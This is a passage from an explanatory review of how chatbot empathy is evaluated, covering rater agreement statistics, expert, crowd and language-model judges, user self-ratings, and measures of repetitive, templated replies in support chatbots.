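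Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 32% that the raters achieved:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call 0.2 to 0.4 fair, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and anything higher substantial, but these boundaries are arbitrary.

On a 1-to-5 scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as harshly as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa usually squares the gap, so a four-point disagreement costs 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha can use the same squared gaps, and it works with any number of raters, even if some of them skip some replies. It compares the average squared gap between scores for the same reply with the average squared gap between any two scores in the study:

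α = 1 − (gap within replies / gap among all scores)

In this invented example, two raters score five replies of mixed quality and five good ones.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed replies, rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed replies, rater B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Good replies, rater A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Good replies, rater B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

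In both sets, the raters differ by one point on two replies, so the average squared gap between scores for the same reply is 0.4. The average squared gap between any two of the ten scores is 3.11 for the mixed replies, which makes alpha 0.87, but only 0.53 for the good replies, which makes alpha 0.25. The raters are equally precise in both sets. A low alpha can therefore mean that the raters were careless or that the replies were about equally good, which is common now that language models write them.

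A related statistic, the intraclass correlation, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 answers to questions about diabetic kidney disease. The intraclass correlation for empathy was 0.552 for a single rater and 0.860 for the average of all five. A standard formula connects the two figures. If single raters agree at r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

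kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.552 and k = 5, this gives 0.860, so a paper can report either a moderate or an excellent figure from the same ratings.

### Experts, crowdworkers and language models on the same conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compares three groups of raters. It uses 50 conversations from each of four datasets: EmpatheticDialogues, EPITOME, Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear. In each conversation, one party shares a problem and a human tries to help. The raters answered each dataset's own questions, 21 in total.

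Three of the paper's authors served as the experts. Two are senior communications professors, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. The language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three of the datasets already had scores from crowdworkers, and the researchers hired 150 people to rate Lend an Ear. Between one and eleven crowdworkers rated each conversation.

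Communication experts agreed least on the EmpatheticDialogues questions, which most chatbot papers use. Their average weighted kappa was 0.41 on those questions, 0.46 on EPITOME, 0.55 on Lend an Ear and 0.60 on Perceived Empathy. The paper's figures for individual pairs of experts average 0.55 for EPITOME instead of 0.46, but EmpatheticDialogues is still lowest.

The table shows agreement on some of the questions. Agreement was much higher on visible behaviour, such as giving advice, than on communicating understanding. The first column gives the median agreement across the three pairs of experts, and the other two compare the experts' median score with the crowd's average and with Gemini's score.

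| Question | Between experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues: empathy | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| EmpatheticDialogues: relevance | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| EmpatheticDialogues: fluency | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| EPITOME: exploring feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| EPITOME: communicating understanding | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Perceived Empathy: practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
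| Lend an Ear: encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Lend an Ear: dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. Agreement with the experts reached 0.58 on 15 questions for Gemini and on one for the crowd. The crowdworkers rated more generously than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of cases where the experts judged a Lend an Ear reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker judged it validating or understanding. The experts never contradicted each other in that way. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers gave people credit for meaning well.

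The comparison favours Gemini, whose figures look slightly better than an expert's. Each expert was compared with one other expert, while Gemini was compared with the median of three, which is less affected by any one rater's quirks. If experts' errors are independent, a fourth expert of the same quality would reach about 0.67 against the other three combined, slightly higher than Gemini's 0.60.

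Unlike the crowdworkers, Gemini was given a guide to empathic communication, with advice such as validating feelings before solving problems, and three sample conversations with experts' scores. The result shows that a language model can apply a standard that experts have explained to it, but not that it would have arrived at that standard by itself, or that crowdworkers with the same guide would have done as badly. In EPITOME, though, crowdworkers had up to an hour of training and still fell short of the experts.

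On the EmpatheticDialogues questions, Gemini agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did on empathy, but less closely on relevance and fluency. A supplementary table in the same paper puts Gemini's agreement at about 0.45 on all three questions, which would place it ahead of the crowd on fluency too, but still behind on relevance. Each figure is based on only 50 conversations, so gaps of 0.1 mean little.

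The experts' answers to the three EmpatheticDialogues questions also overlapped heavily. The variance inflation factor was above 10 for all three, as it was for most of the Perceived Empathy questions. Any two of the three scores therefore explained more than 90% of the variation in the third.

The questions may overlap less than the variance inflation factor suggests. If they were near-duplicates, the experts should have agreed about equally on each, but their agreement was 0.53 on empathy and 0.28 on fluency. The factor would also be too high if the regression used to calculate it had no intercept, because all the scores are well above zero.

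### People in the conversation and people reading it later

All the raters in that comparison were outsiders who read other people's conversations. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, tested how well outsiders' scores match those of the people who had the conversation. They used the 1,920 iEval conversations, which the participants had already rated. In October 2023, three other Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read each conversation and answered the same questions.

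The 441 outsiders completed 964 assignments. Svikhnushina and Pu rejected 244, about a quarter, because of suspicious completion times or contradictory answers to oppositely worded versions of the same question. Agreement among the remaining ratings was still low, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. The four chatbots differed widely in quality, so similar replies can't explain the low agreement.

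Haste could be part of the explanation. The 720 accepted assignments covered 1,920 conversations three times each, or eight conversations per assignment. Workers spent an average of 7.6 minutes on an assignment, which is less than a minute to read each conversation and answer six questions about it.

The outsiders also missed differences that the participants had noticed. Their rankings barely depended on whether the conversation was about good or bad news, did not separate MEED from Plain, although the participants' rankings did, and set only one chatbot clearly apart from the rest. The F statistic for good news against bad news was 43.17 among participants and 0.87 among outsiders. This statistic compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them, and is about 1 when there is no real difference.

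For individual conversations, the outsiders' scores correlated at 0.32 with the participants' scores. GPT-4, which received detailed instructions, reached 0.59. Averages for whole systems agreed much more closely, at 0.97 for outsiders and 0.99 for GPT-4, but these correlations seem to rest on only eight averages (four chatbots, each with good and bad news). The rank correlations for the averages were 0.61 for outsiders, which could be due to chance, and 0.83 for GPT-4.

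Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that outsiders miss much of what participants experience, and that GPT-4 is a better substitute. But noise in the outsiders' ratings could account for most of GPT-4's advantage. If single outsiders agree at 0.11, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of three a reliability of about 0.27. Scores that unreliable can't correlate with anything at more than about 0.52, the square root of 0.27. Dividing the outsiders' correlation of 0.32 by 0.52 gives about 0.6, roughly what a very large group of outsiders would achieve and about the same as GPT-4.

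This rough calculation assumes that the 0.32 comes from the average of the three outsiders' ratings. It suggests that GPT-4 rates more consistently than a hurried worker but may not detect more in the conversation than outsiders do collectively. A reliability of 0.8 would take more than 30 outsiders per conversation.

### Why other studies report more agreement

Papers that introduce new chatbots usually report much higher agreement. Fu and colleagues had three annotators score replies from E-CORE and competing systems, and the annotators' scores correlated at 0.64 on average. Yang and colleagues reported kappas of 0.42 to 0.46 for three crowdworkers who compared replies from IAMM and other systems. In *RADE*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023) had 40 annotators score replies to contexts from EmpatheticDialogues, with at least three annotators per reply, and reported a kappa of 0.554.

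| Study | Raters | What they judged | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svikhnushina and Pu | 441 crowdworkers | Whole conversations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 crowdworkers | Which of two replies is better | Fleiss's kappa | 0.42 to 0.46 |
| Shi and colleagues | 40 annotators | Single replies, next to a scored human reply | Fleiss's kappa | 0.554 |
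| Fu and colleagues | 3 annotators | Single replies | Spearman's correlation | 0.64 |

Fleiss's kappa extends kappa to more than two raters. Spearman's correlation compares only the order in which raters rank the replies. If one rater gives four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their correlation is 1, but alpha is 0.71 because the second rater always scores one point lower. The choice of statistic therefore accounts for some of the gap between 0.64 and 0.11, but probably not much.

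Shared reference points probably matter more. Fu and colleagues told their annotators what a 1, a 3 and a 5 meant. Shi and colleagues showed theirs a scored human reply to the same context, so raters only had to judge how much better or worse the new reply was. Shi and colleagues' 40 annotators still agreed reasonably well, so a large pool of raters doesn't rule out agreement. The iEval raters had no scored example and had to form one impression of several replies.

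A shared reference point can make raters agree even when their scores are wrong. If the human reply is scored 4 but deserves a 2, all the raters will make similar mistakes and their kappa will stay high. Annotators could correct that score, but only if they noticed the error. None of these studies compared raters with and without the scored reply on the same conversations, which would show how much of the agreement comes from the reply.

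### Users who rate their own conversations

The participants in iEval acted out situations from a dataset. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from people with their own tasks and problems. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations, each with one of four chatbots based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. About 44% of the conversations were about information tasks, 30% about personal issues and 26% about problems at work.

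After each conversation, the users rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good" for empathy overall and for seven aspects of it, such as understanding their feelings, understanding their goals and remembering what they had said. They could also mark empathy as not applicable, and did so for more than half of the 6,997 replies. In most chatbot studies, outside raters have to give every reply an empathy score, even when the user didn't want empathy.

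The users then rated the whole conversation. Conversations in which the user rated at least one reply poor on any aspect scored 0.66 points lower overall on the five-point scale, after controlling for the chatbot and the user's characteristics. The chatbot instructed to be empathetic scored 0.35 to 0.47 points higher than the other three.

Ratings on the seven aspects mostly rose and fell together. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and not agreement between raters, was 0.94 for whole conversations. As with the experts, several questions about empathy produced something close to one general impression. However, 8.4% of the replies rated on all seven aspects were rated good on one aspect and poor on another.

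Some of the ratings rested on things that no outsider could have known. One user typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning a firm but kind style of leadership, and the chatbot replied about adopting a child. Another message got a poor rating because the user had hoped for videos but never asked for any. An outsider would probably have found the first reply reasonable and would have had no reason to mark down the second.

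Users' ratings have their own biases. Users who trusted AI more gave higher scores, by about 0.2 points for each point on the trust scale. The measured factors, including the chatbot, the user's age and attitudes, and whether the chatbot gave a poor reply, explained about 29% of the variation in overall ratings. Remaining differences between users explained another 20%. One user could therefore consistently give higher scores than another for equally good conversations.

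### Can a language model do the rating?

A language model can read a long guide before every rating, which crowdworkers tend not to do, and it doesn't get tired or hurry. It also seems to have trouble with the same questions as people. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* reports intraclass correlations of 0.601 to 0.749 on four aspects of therapists' empathy. The two lowest were for emotional reactions and reflection, where human raters also agreed least with each other. If a model's ratings are poor mostly where people disagree, the problem may be the question itself.

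The main worry is that the judge responds to the phrases that usually accompany empathy. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers who compared experts with language models, says in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) that the models are good at identifying the "grammar and idioms of empathic expression". He means it as praise, but idioms are easy to produce without understanding. A judge that looks for warm phrases would also reward over-validation, which Groh warns about in the same article, such as telling someone that they did everything right to avoid a hard truth.

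The scores for dismissing emotions are the best evidence for the worry. A dismissive reply can sound friendly, so the rater has to imagine how it would feel to receive it. Gemini's agreement with the experts was low (kappa 0.17), and in the supplementary table all three models' agreement was between 0.05 and 0.14 with either of two prompting methods. On encouraging elaboration, where a rater can mostly look for open questions, Gemini reached 0.86. Dismissive replies may also have been rare in the sample, which can lower kappa, but the experts reached 0.49 with each other on the same 50 conversations.

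That comparison is also limited because humans wrote all the supportive replies. *EmplifAI* (2026) tested a Gemini judge on Japanese medical dialogues in which language models wrote the replies. The judge's empathy scores correlated at 0.61 with crowdworkers' scores for replies from a Japanese model with 13 billion parameters. For replies from an OpenAI model, the judge and the crowdworkers reached conflicting conclusions. Where the scores differed most, the researchers found that the judge had rewarded formality, accurate information and suitable advice, and rated the replies as flawless, while the human raters wanted emotional validation.

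Politeness and correctness, not warm phrases, misled the judge in that case. Language models reliably produce polite and correct text, so a judge that rewards these features will have trouble detecting what their replies lack. Shi and colleagues also cite research showing that automatic scorers favour text from models similar to themselves. The four iEval chatbots were small and had little in common with GPT-4, so GPT-4's good result there doesn't show how it would judge models similar to itself.

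Suh and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a judge on 672 of their conversations. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.369 with the users' own. On a five-level scale, it put 48.7% of the conversations at the same level as the user's rating, but always answering "very good" would have been right for 47%. It was within one level of the user's rating 96% of the time, but always answering "good" would have been within one level 97% of the time, because only 20 of the 672 conversations averaged "poor" or "very poor".

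GPT-4's correlation with iEval participants was considerably higher, at 0.59, probably because the iEval chatbots ranged from sensible to incoherent. A judge can easily spot incoherence, but evaluators of current chatbots need to know which of two competent conversations left the user feeling better understood, which is much harder to judge. Models stronger than GPT-4o might do better, but they still wouldn't have access to expectations the user never wrote down.

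A judge's validation score also depends on how researchers calculate it. Many papers treat the experts' median score as the correct answer and report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of correct cases that the judge flags. For one Perceived Empathy question, whether the person would feel accepted, one expert's agreement with the crowd gave an average F1 of 68.4 out of 100 when researchers reduced the seven-point scale to two categories. The F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on where they drew the line. With all seven points, it was 16.4.

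A language model that researchers have checked against experts is probably a better rater than one or two crowdworkers on narrow questions about visible behaviour, such as whether a reply contains unsolicited advice. The evidence for this is weaker for general empathy ratings, and poor for ranking good chatbots by how their users felt.

### Noise or real difference

Low agreement can mean that raters made mistakes or that they saw the reply differently. Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of mistakes, but it doesn't resolve real differences of opinion.

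*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) separates some of the sources of variation in scores. Participants rated advice that was written by humans or AI and labelled as one or the other. The table shows how much of the variation came from the rater's general tendency to score high or low, and how much from the text.

| Rating | Due to the rater | Due to the text |
|---|---|---|
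| Overall quality | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Cognitive empathy | 18.1% | 11.4% |
| Emotional empathy | 31.0% | 10.9% |
| Motivational empathy | 27.3% | 8.4% |

For all four ratings, scores varied more with the rater than with the text. The share of variation due to the text is also roughly the agreement to expect between two random raters, so the outsiders' alphas of 0.05 to 0.11 are less unusual than they look. Correcting for strict and lenient raters would raise the expected agreement on emotional empathy only from 0.11 to about 0.16. Neither the text nor the rater's overall strictness explains the other 58% of the variation in that rating. It mixes individual reactions to particular texts with inconsistency, and the two can't be separated with only one score per person per text.

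Some of the disagreement may come from raters' beliefs about who wrote the reply. The AI-written texts averaged 3.39 for emotional empathy when labelled as human-written and 3.05 when labelled as AI-written, and scores for the human-written texts dropped by about as much. In a study without labels, raters who suspect a chatbot may mark the reply down while others don't.

People who receive support may also judge by a different standard from experts. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, those who had shared a problem rated the reply on six of the nine questions. Their median kappa was 0.33 with crowdworkers and 0.11 with experts. The researchers caution that recipients and crowdworkers may both be generous, since recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 out of 7. Similar generosity raises weighted kappa, which penalizes differences in the overall level of scores. A rank correlation would show whether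 the two groups also agreed on which replies were better.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) found a similar split in 237 conversations with three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot. Empathy ratings by a language model differed significantly between the versions, although not between the standard version and the one designed to be empathetic. The users struggled to tell the levels of empathy apart. Users can't be wrong about how much empathy they perceived, but they can overlook what the text does, so a trained rater or a carefully checked model is the better authority if the score is meant to measure that.

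Disagreements between raters can be easier to interpret when the rating form records whether a behaviour is present separately from how severe it is. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that does this for behaviours such as endorsing what the user says. If two raters give a reply a 2 and a 4, they may have noticed different things or weighed the same thing differently, and the separate records show which. In this method, a language model does most of the rating and clinically trained annotators check it.

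To test whether raters disagree because of noise or real differences in judgment, researchers could have each rater score some of the replies again a few weeks later. If raters contradict their own earlier scores about as much as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise, which more raters or clearer questions will reduce. If they repeat their own scores but still disagree with each other, the differences are real, and researchers should report who gave which scores.

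## Single replies and whole conversations

In most of the studies so far, a rater scores one reply to one context and moves on to another system's reply, whereas a user reads every reply in a conversation. A chatbot that gives everyone the same few answers can therefore bore its users and still get good scores.

### A program with two replies

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that answers positive messages with "I'm happy to hear that" and negative ones with "I'm sorry to hear that". One person writes that their cat is sick, another writes that they feel upset, and both get the second answer. If different raters judge the two exchanges, each sees a fluent reply that fits the message and expresses concern. The repetition is noticeable only when one person reads both exchanges,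 or when the cat's owner keeps talking and gets the same reply to every piece of bad news.

Lee and colleagues write that the two-reply program would always pass as empathetic, relevant and fluent. That is probably too strong, and they did not test the program with raters. A rater using the KEMP study's definition of empathy, which requires only a fitting emotion, might well give it a 4 or a 5. A rater asked about understanding, as in Rashkin and colleagues' study, might give it a 3, because the reply would suit any bad news. But SEEK, a published system, scored only 3.02 for empathy with its own developers' raters, so even a 3 would put the program about level with it.

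### Nine systems on the same 5,255 prompts

To find out how close real systems come to this, Lee and colleagues surveyed 21 empathetic chatbots from language-technology conferences. The developers of 14 had used both 1-to-5 ratings and an A/B test. Lee and colleagues analysed the nine systems that had public code and were trained on EmpatheticDialogues. Rashkin and colleagues' original system, one of the nine, and the human listeners served as baselines.

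The prompts came from the dataset's whole test set, which has 5,255 listener replies. For each one, the system received the human conversation before it and wrote its own reply. All the systems therefore answered identical prompts, but none had to continue from its own earlier replies.

Software then scored the replies on four properties that research on counselling connects with empathy. The first was specificity, the degree to which a reply deals with this person's situation and not with generalities. Lee and colleagues measured it with normalized inverse document frequency (NIDF), which See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, had used to make a chatbot's replies less bland. A word scores higher the fewer replies it appears in:

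IDF(w) = log(R / c)

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − lowest IDF) / (highest IDF − lowest IDF)

R is the number of replies in the dataset and c is the number that contain the word w. The most common word has the lowest IDF and an NIDF of 0, and the rarest has the highest IDF and an NIDF of 1. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 replies, with the most common word in 500 of them and the rarest in one. If "sorry" appears in 200 replies and "surgery" in 5, their NIDFs are 0.15 and 0.74. A reply's specificity is the average NIDF of its words, so a reply containing only these two words scores 0.44.

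All nine systems were less specific than the human listeners. Most were within 0.005 of Rashkin and colleagues' system, and four scored below it, so the emotion trackers and commonsense databases that later developers added had hardly made the replies more specific. A high NIDF doesn't guarantee a good reply. When See and colleagues pushed their chatbot towards rare words, its reply to someone studying law changed from "That sounds like a lot of fun!", with an NIDF of 17%, to a string of fragments from several languages, with an NIDF of 72%.

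The next two measures gave similar results. A program trained to grade counsellors scored all but one of the systems lower than the human listeners for reflecting the user's feelings back, although the humans also scored low. MoEL and MIME, from 2019 and 2020, often matched the emotional strength of the user's words better than newer systems did.

The clearest results concern diversity. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly finds the phrase with the highest product of length and frequency and replaces it with a placeholder. In their example, a system produces "I am so sorry to hear that", "I am so sorry, stay strong" and "I am so sorry to hear the news". The phrase "I am so sorry" has four words and occurs three times, so it scores 12 and becomes placeholder 1. The sequence "placeholder 1, to, hear" then has three elements and occurs twice, so it becomes placeholder 2. The program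 stops when no sequence of two or more elements repeats.

Lee and colleagues call the folded replies templates and arrange them in a response trie, a tree in which replies that start with the same words share a branch until their wording differs. A system that relies on stock phrases produces a small tree with many placeholder nodes.

| Source of replies | Distinct templates | Share of the 5,255 replies | Placeholders as share of tree | Different first words |
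|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 5,201 | 99.0% | 13.1% | 407 |
| EmoCause | 4,795 | 91.2% | 22.7% | 759 |
| MIME | 4,719 | 89.8% | 26.7% | 17 |
| EmpHi | 3,386 | 64.4% | 35.3% | 25 |
| Rashkin and colleagues' system | 2,614 | 49.7% | 39.4% | 37 |
| CARE | 1,921 | 36.6% | 46.9% | 21 |
| SEEK | 1,009 | 19.2% | 51.3% | 23 |
| MoEL | 984 | 18.7% | 53.7% | 20 |
| KEMP | 925 | 17.6% | 49.9% | 10 |
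| CEM | 795 | 15.1% | 52.1% | 23 |

CEM used each of its replies between six and seven times on average. Four of the nine systems had fewer than one template for every five prompts, and all four were newer than Rashkin and colleagues' system, which had one for every two.

The word "templates" is slightly misleading. Folding never merges two different replies, so the count is the number of distinct replies, and "I'm sorry about your cat" and "I'm sorry about your dog" would count as two. The other columns show some of the repetition that this count misses. MIME has almost as many distinct replies as the humans, but all of them begin with one of 17 words. Variety does not indicate quality, since MIME came last in iEval. EmoCause, which looks for the cause of the user's emotion, has the most varied openings of all, but the table does not measure their quality.

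Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated these automatic measures with a human study, and that one would be needed before anyone used them as a benchmark. Their test also mostly detects a system repeating itself to different people, because it has only about two replies per conversation. Someone who reads "I'm sorry to hear that" once doesn't know that hundreds of others got the same reply. Researchers would need to ask people who have talked with a system whether repetition spoils the conversation.

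### What happens over 30 turns

Finch and colleagues tested CEM in whole conversations in a pilot study. Ten students held 30-turn conversations with six chatbots and gave each conversation one whole-number rating from 1 to 5 for overall quality. CEM averaged 1.1 over 12 conversations, which means it received eleven 1s and one 2. The best chatbot averaged 4.1. Finch and colleagues dropped CEM from their main study even though they considered its single replies reasonable. Fu and colleagues' raters, who saw one reply at a time, had rated CEM more fluent than four similar systems.

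That score of 1.1 covers every fault at once, so it does not isolate repetition. See and colleagues came closer by penalising one small chatbot for choosing word pairs it had already used, without retraining it. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 versions of the chatbot, then answered eight questions, one of them about repetition. See and colleagues had lengthened the conversations to six turns because they considered this necessary for judging repetitiveness. Controlling repetition improved the scores on all eight questions and brought them close to those of human partners on everything except how human the chatbot seemed. In iEval, too, repetitiveness counted against a chatbot almost as much as empathy counted for it.

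### Do current language models still repeat themselves?

Unlike CEM, language models rarely give everyone the same sentence, but they tend to use the same tactics in the same order. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) divide supportive writing into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice and asking questions. For 101 Reddit posts, they collected replies from three language models and from people with a background in psychology. Raters gave the models' replies average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, and the people's replies 3.71.

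A single template fitted 83 to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. Replies that fit it open by paraphrasing and validating, sometimes after an expression of sympathy, and then alternate between advice or information and encouragement. On 1,000 further posts, the same template fitted 60 to 83% of replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, but only 6% of popular replies by Reddit users. The people and the models answered the same posts, so differences between posts cannot explain the gap. Part of it arises because 68% of the Reddit users told personal stories, a habit that the models lack and the template doesn't include.

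Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, tracked the same ten tactics across conversations. They collected 322 emotional-support conversations, containing 1,719 replies, that people had held with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and compared these with 50 conversations from Lend an Ear in which humans gave the support. They trained a language model to label the tactics in each sentence, and it achieved an average F1 of 0.80 on human-written replies. They then calculated "stickiness", the probability that a tactic in one reply appears again in the supporter's next reply.

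| Supporter | Stickiness | Shared word pairs between consecutive replies | Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.27 | 0.022 | 0.865 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.100 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.089 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.860 |

The models reused a tactic about twice as often as the humans did, and BERTScore, a standard automatic measure, does not detect this repetition. The tactic they repeated most was advice, which appeared in 64 to 89% of their replies and tended to recur in the next reply.

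Some of this gap probably comes from length. The human replies averaged 21 words and two tactics, while two small Qwen models in the same study, told to be empathetic, used about 4.5 tactics per reply. Choosing two of the ten tactics at random for each reply would repeat a given tactic 20% of the time, and choosing 4.5 would repeat it 45% of the time. But length doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhan and colleagues also compared how often each tactic followed replies that did and did not contain it, and found little difference for humans but a large one for the models. The users differed too, which may have contributed, since a person who keeps asking for advice will keep getting it.

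Reusing a tactic is not always a fault. In one of the study's own examples, the human supporter asks a question in each of the first five replies, as a good listener might. The evidence that users mind is weak. In 69 conversations from Suh and colleagues' study, stickiness had a rank correlation of −0.287 with willingness to use the system again. That was the only significant result among eight correlations, and it would not be significant after correcting for all eight tests.

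More worryingly, when Zhan and colleagues trained the larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for empathetic replies, its average empathy score from a language-model judge rose from 3.75 to 4.62, but its stickiness also rose, from 0.57 to 0.67. Adding a reward for departing from the tactics of the previous reply raised empathy to 4.67 and cut stickiness to 0.42. Stickiness fell to 0.40, with hardly any change in empathy, when the researchers simply told the untrained model which tactics the earlier replies had used. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of repetition, but they have no reason to try if they look only at the empathy score. As in Lee and colleagues' test, the model always continued from a human supporter's replies, so the results might differ if it continued from its own.

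*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on newer models. Eight experienced counsellors played difficult clients with Chinese support chatbots, and complained of repeated validation and template-like phrasing. The researchers then ran 17 systems through conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated clients who were evasive or hostile. A language model scored the systems from 1 to 5 on several measures, including redundancy, where a higher score means less repetition. On redundancy, GPT-5.4 scored 3.46, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 2.80 and GPT-4o 1.64. The two GPT models scored 30% and 46% lower than with cooperative clients, so although the newer one did much better, a test with easy clients would have missed most of the problem in both. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark comparing human and AI supporters, also finds that models rely on reassurance, acknowledgement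 and encouragement, while humans spread their effort over more strategies.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 language models repeat themselves and one another even on open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that much of the similarity, though not all, comes from answering the same prompt. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied. A study of repetition in chatbots should therefore compare the model with people who answered the same messages, and include the instructions the model received.

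### What a rating study would have to change

The easiest change is to give one rater many replies from the same system. A rater who read CEM's replies to 100 randomly chosen prompts from Lee and colleagues would see at least five pairs of identical replies on average. This takes no extra ratings, but each rating provides less information. In the study of human- and AI-written advice, 31% of the variation in emotional-empathy scores came from the rater. At that level, 100 scores from ten raters who each judged ten replies would provide about as much information as 26 independent scores, since 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.31) ≈ 26. Having every rater judge ten replies from every system would cancel much of the effect of strict and lenient raters, but with five systems each rater would have to judge 50 replies.

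Annotators who notice repetition also need a place on the form to report it. The KEMP study had three annotators and 100 dialogues, so each annotator probably read several of KEMP's replies more than once. They rated empathy, relevance and fluency, and a repeated reply can deserve full marks on all three.

The next change is to have raters talk to the chatbot. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) measured how much time this takes, using conversations of six turns per speaker. Rating one system took 4.39 hours of crowdworkers' time, for an average of 68 conversations. Comparing whole conversations from two systems took 6.03 hours per question. Five systems would need about 22 hours if raters judged them one at a time, and about 60 hours for a single question if raters compared all ten pairs. Direct comparison may still be worth the extra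 time, because Smith and colleagues found it better at revealing patterns that build up over a conversation, such as the typical length of replies.

Live conversations also lack the shared contexts that make the standard design fair, since each one develops differently. In Smith and colleagues' data, later replies influenced the final rating more than earlier ones, so a single score at the end may miss early repetition. Live tests of emotional support also raise ethical concerns. Zhan and colleagues did not run them because participants would have had to share distressing experiences with an experimental system, which calls for safeguards such as access to human help. Role-play, as in iEval, avoids this problem but is less realistic.

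Finally, the form needs a question about repetition. Answering it takes only seconds per conversation, but raters may not agree. In *MEDAL* (2025), a multilingual chatbot benchmark, annotators agreed on whether a chatbot was repetitive in just over 74% of cases, compared with more than 95% for unsafe or factually wrong replies. If each annotator had called 15% of the chatbots' conversations repetitive, they would have agreed about that often by chance. In Finch and colleagues' method, annotators train on three practice conversations, then judge a narrower question: whether each reply inappropriately repeats information from earlier in the dialogue. This takes longer because they have to label every reply. Counting identical replies takes almost no effort and could go in every results table, although it would miss repeated tactics, which are now the more common problem.

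Even a long session may be too short to show how users will respond to a chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people rated their conversations with a chatbot over a month. At first they found a relationship-seeking version more engaging, but its appeal faded, while ratings of helpfulness held steady. By contrast, in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), perceived empathy rose by 35% over the study among people who used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes. Only repeated ratings from the same users can show whether a particular chatbot's scores will rise or fall, and collecting them takes weeks.

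## Detecting an emotion and understanding a person

Developers of emotion-aware chatbots often report emotion accuracy, the share of conversations in which the system's predicted label matches the dataset's. But a listener can name an emotion correctly without caring about the person, or knowing why they feel it or what they want from the conversation.

### One message, four things to get right

Suppose a nurse writes, "I finally got the promotion," but she is dreading it. She applied because her manager pushed her to, she would have to manage her two closest friends, and she wants to tell someone that she may turn it down. Each of these invented replies gets more right than the one above it.

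| What the chatbot has worked out | Reply | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only that she was promoted | "Congratulations! You must be so proud." | She is dreading it |
| The emotion | "New jobs are scary, but you'll pick it up in no time." | The work doesn't worry her |
| The emotion and its cause | "Managing friends is hard. Set clear boundaries from day one." | She may not take the job |
| The emotion, its cause and what she wants | "You'd be their boss, and you never asked for that. Do you want to say no?" | Nothing that the text can show |

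An emotion classifier would probably lead a chatbot to congratulate the nurse, since the promotion example from Rashkin and colleagues is labeled "proud". A human listener might well also assume she is proud, because her message doesn't reveal her dread. A good listener would ask how she feels about the promotion and use the answer, but asking doesn't raise an emotion accuracy score.

Even the last reply doesn't show that the chatbot cares, because a con artist could work out what she feels, why, and what she wants, and then use it against her. A devoted friend may also misread her completely.

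### Does an emotion label improve the reply?

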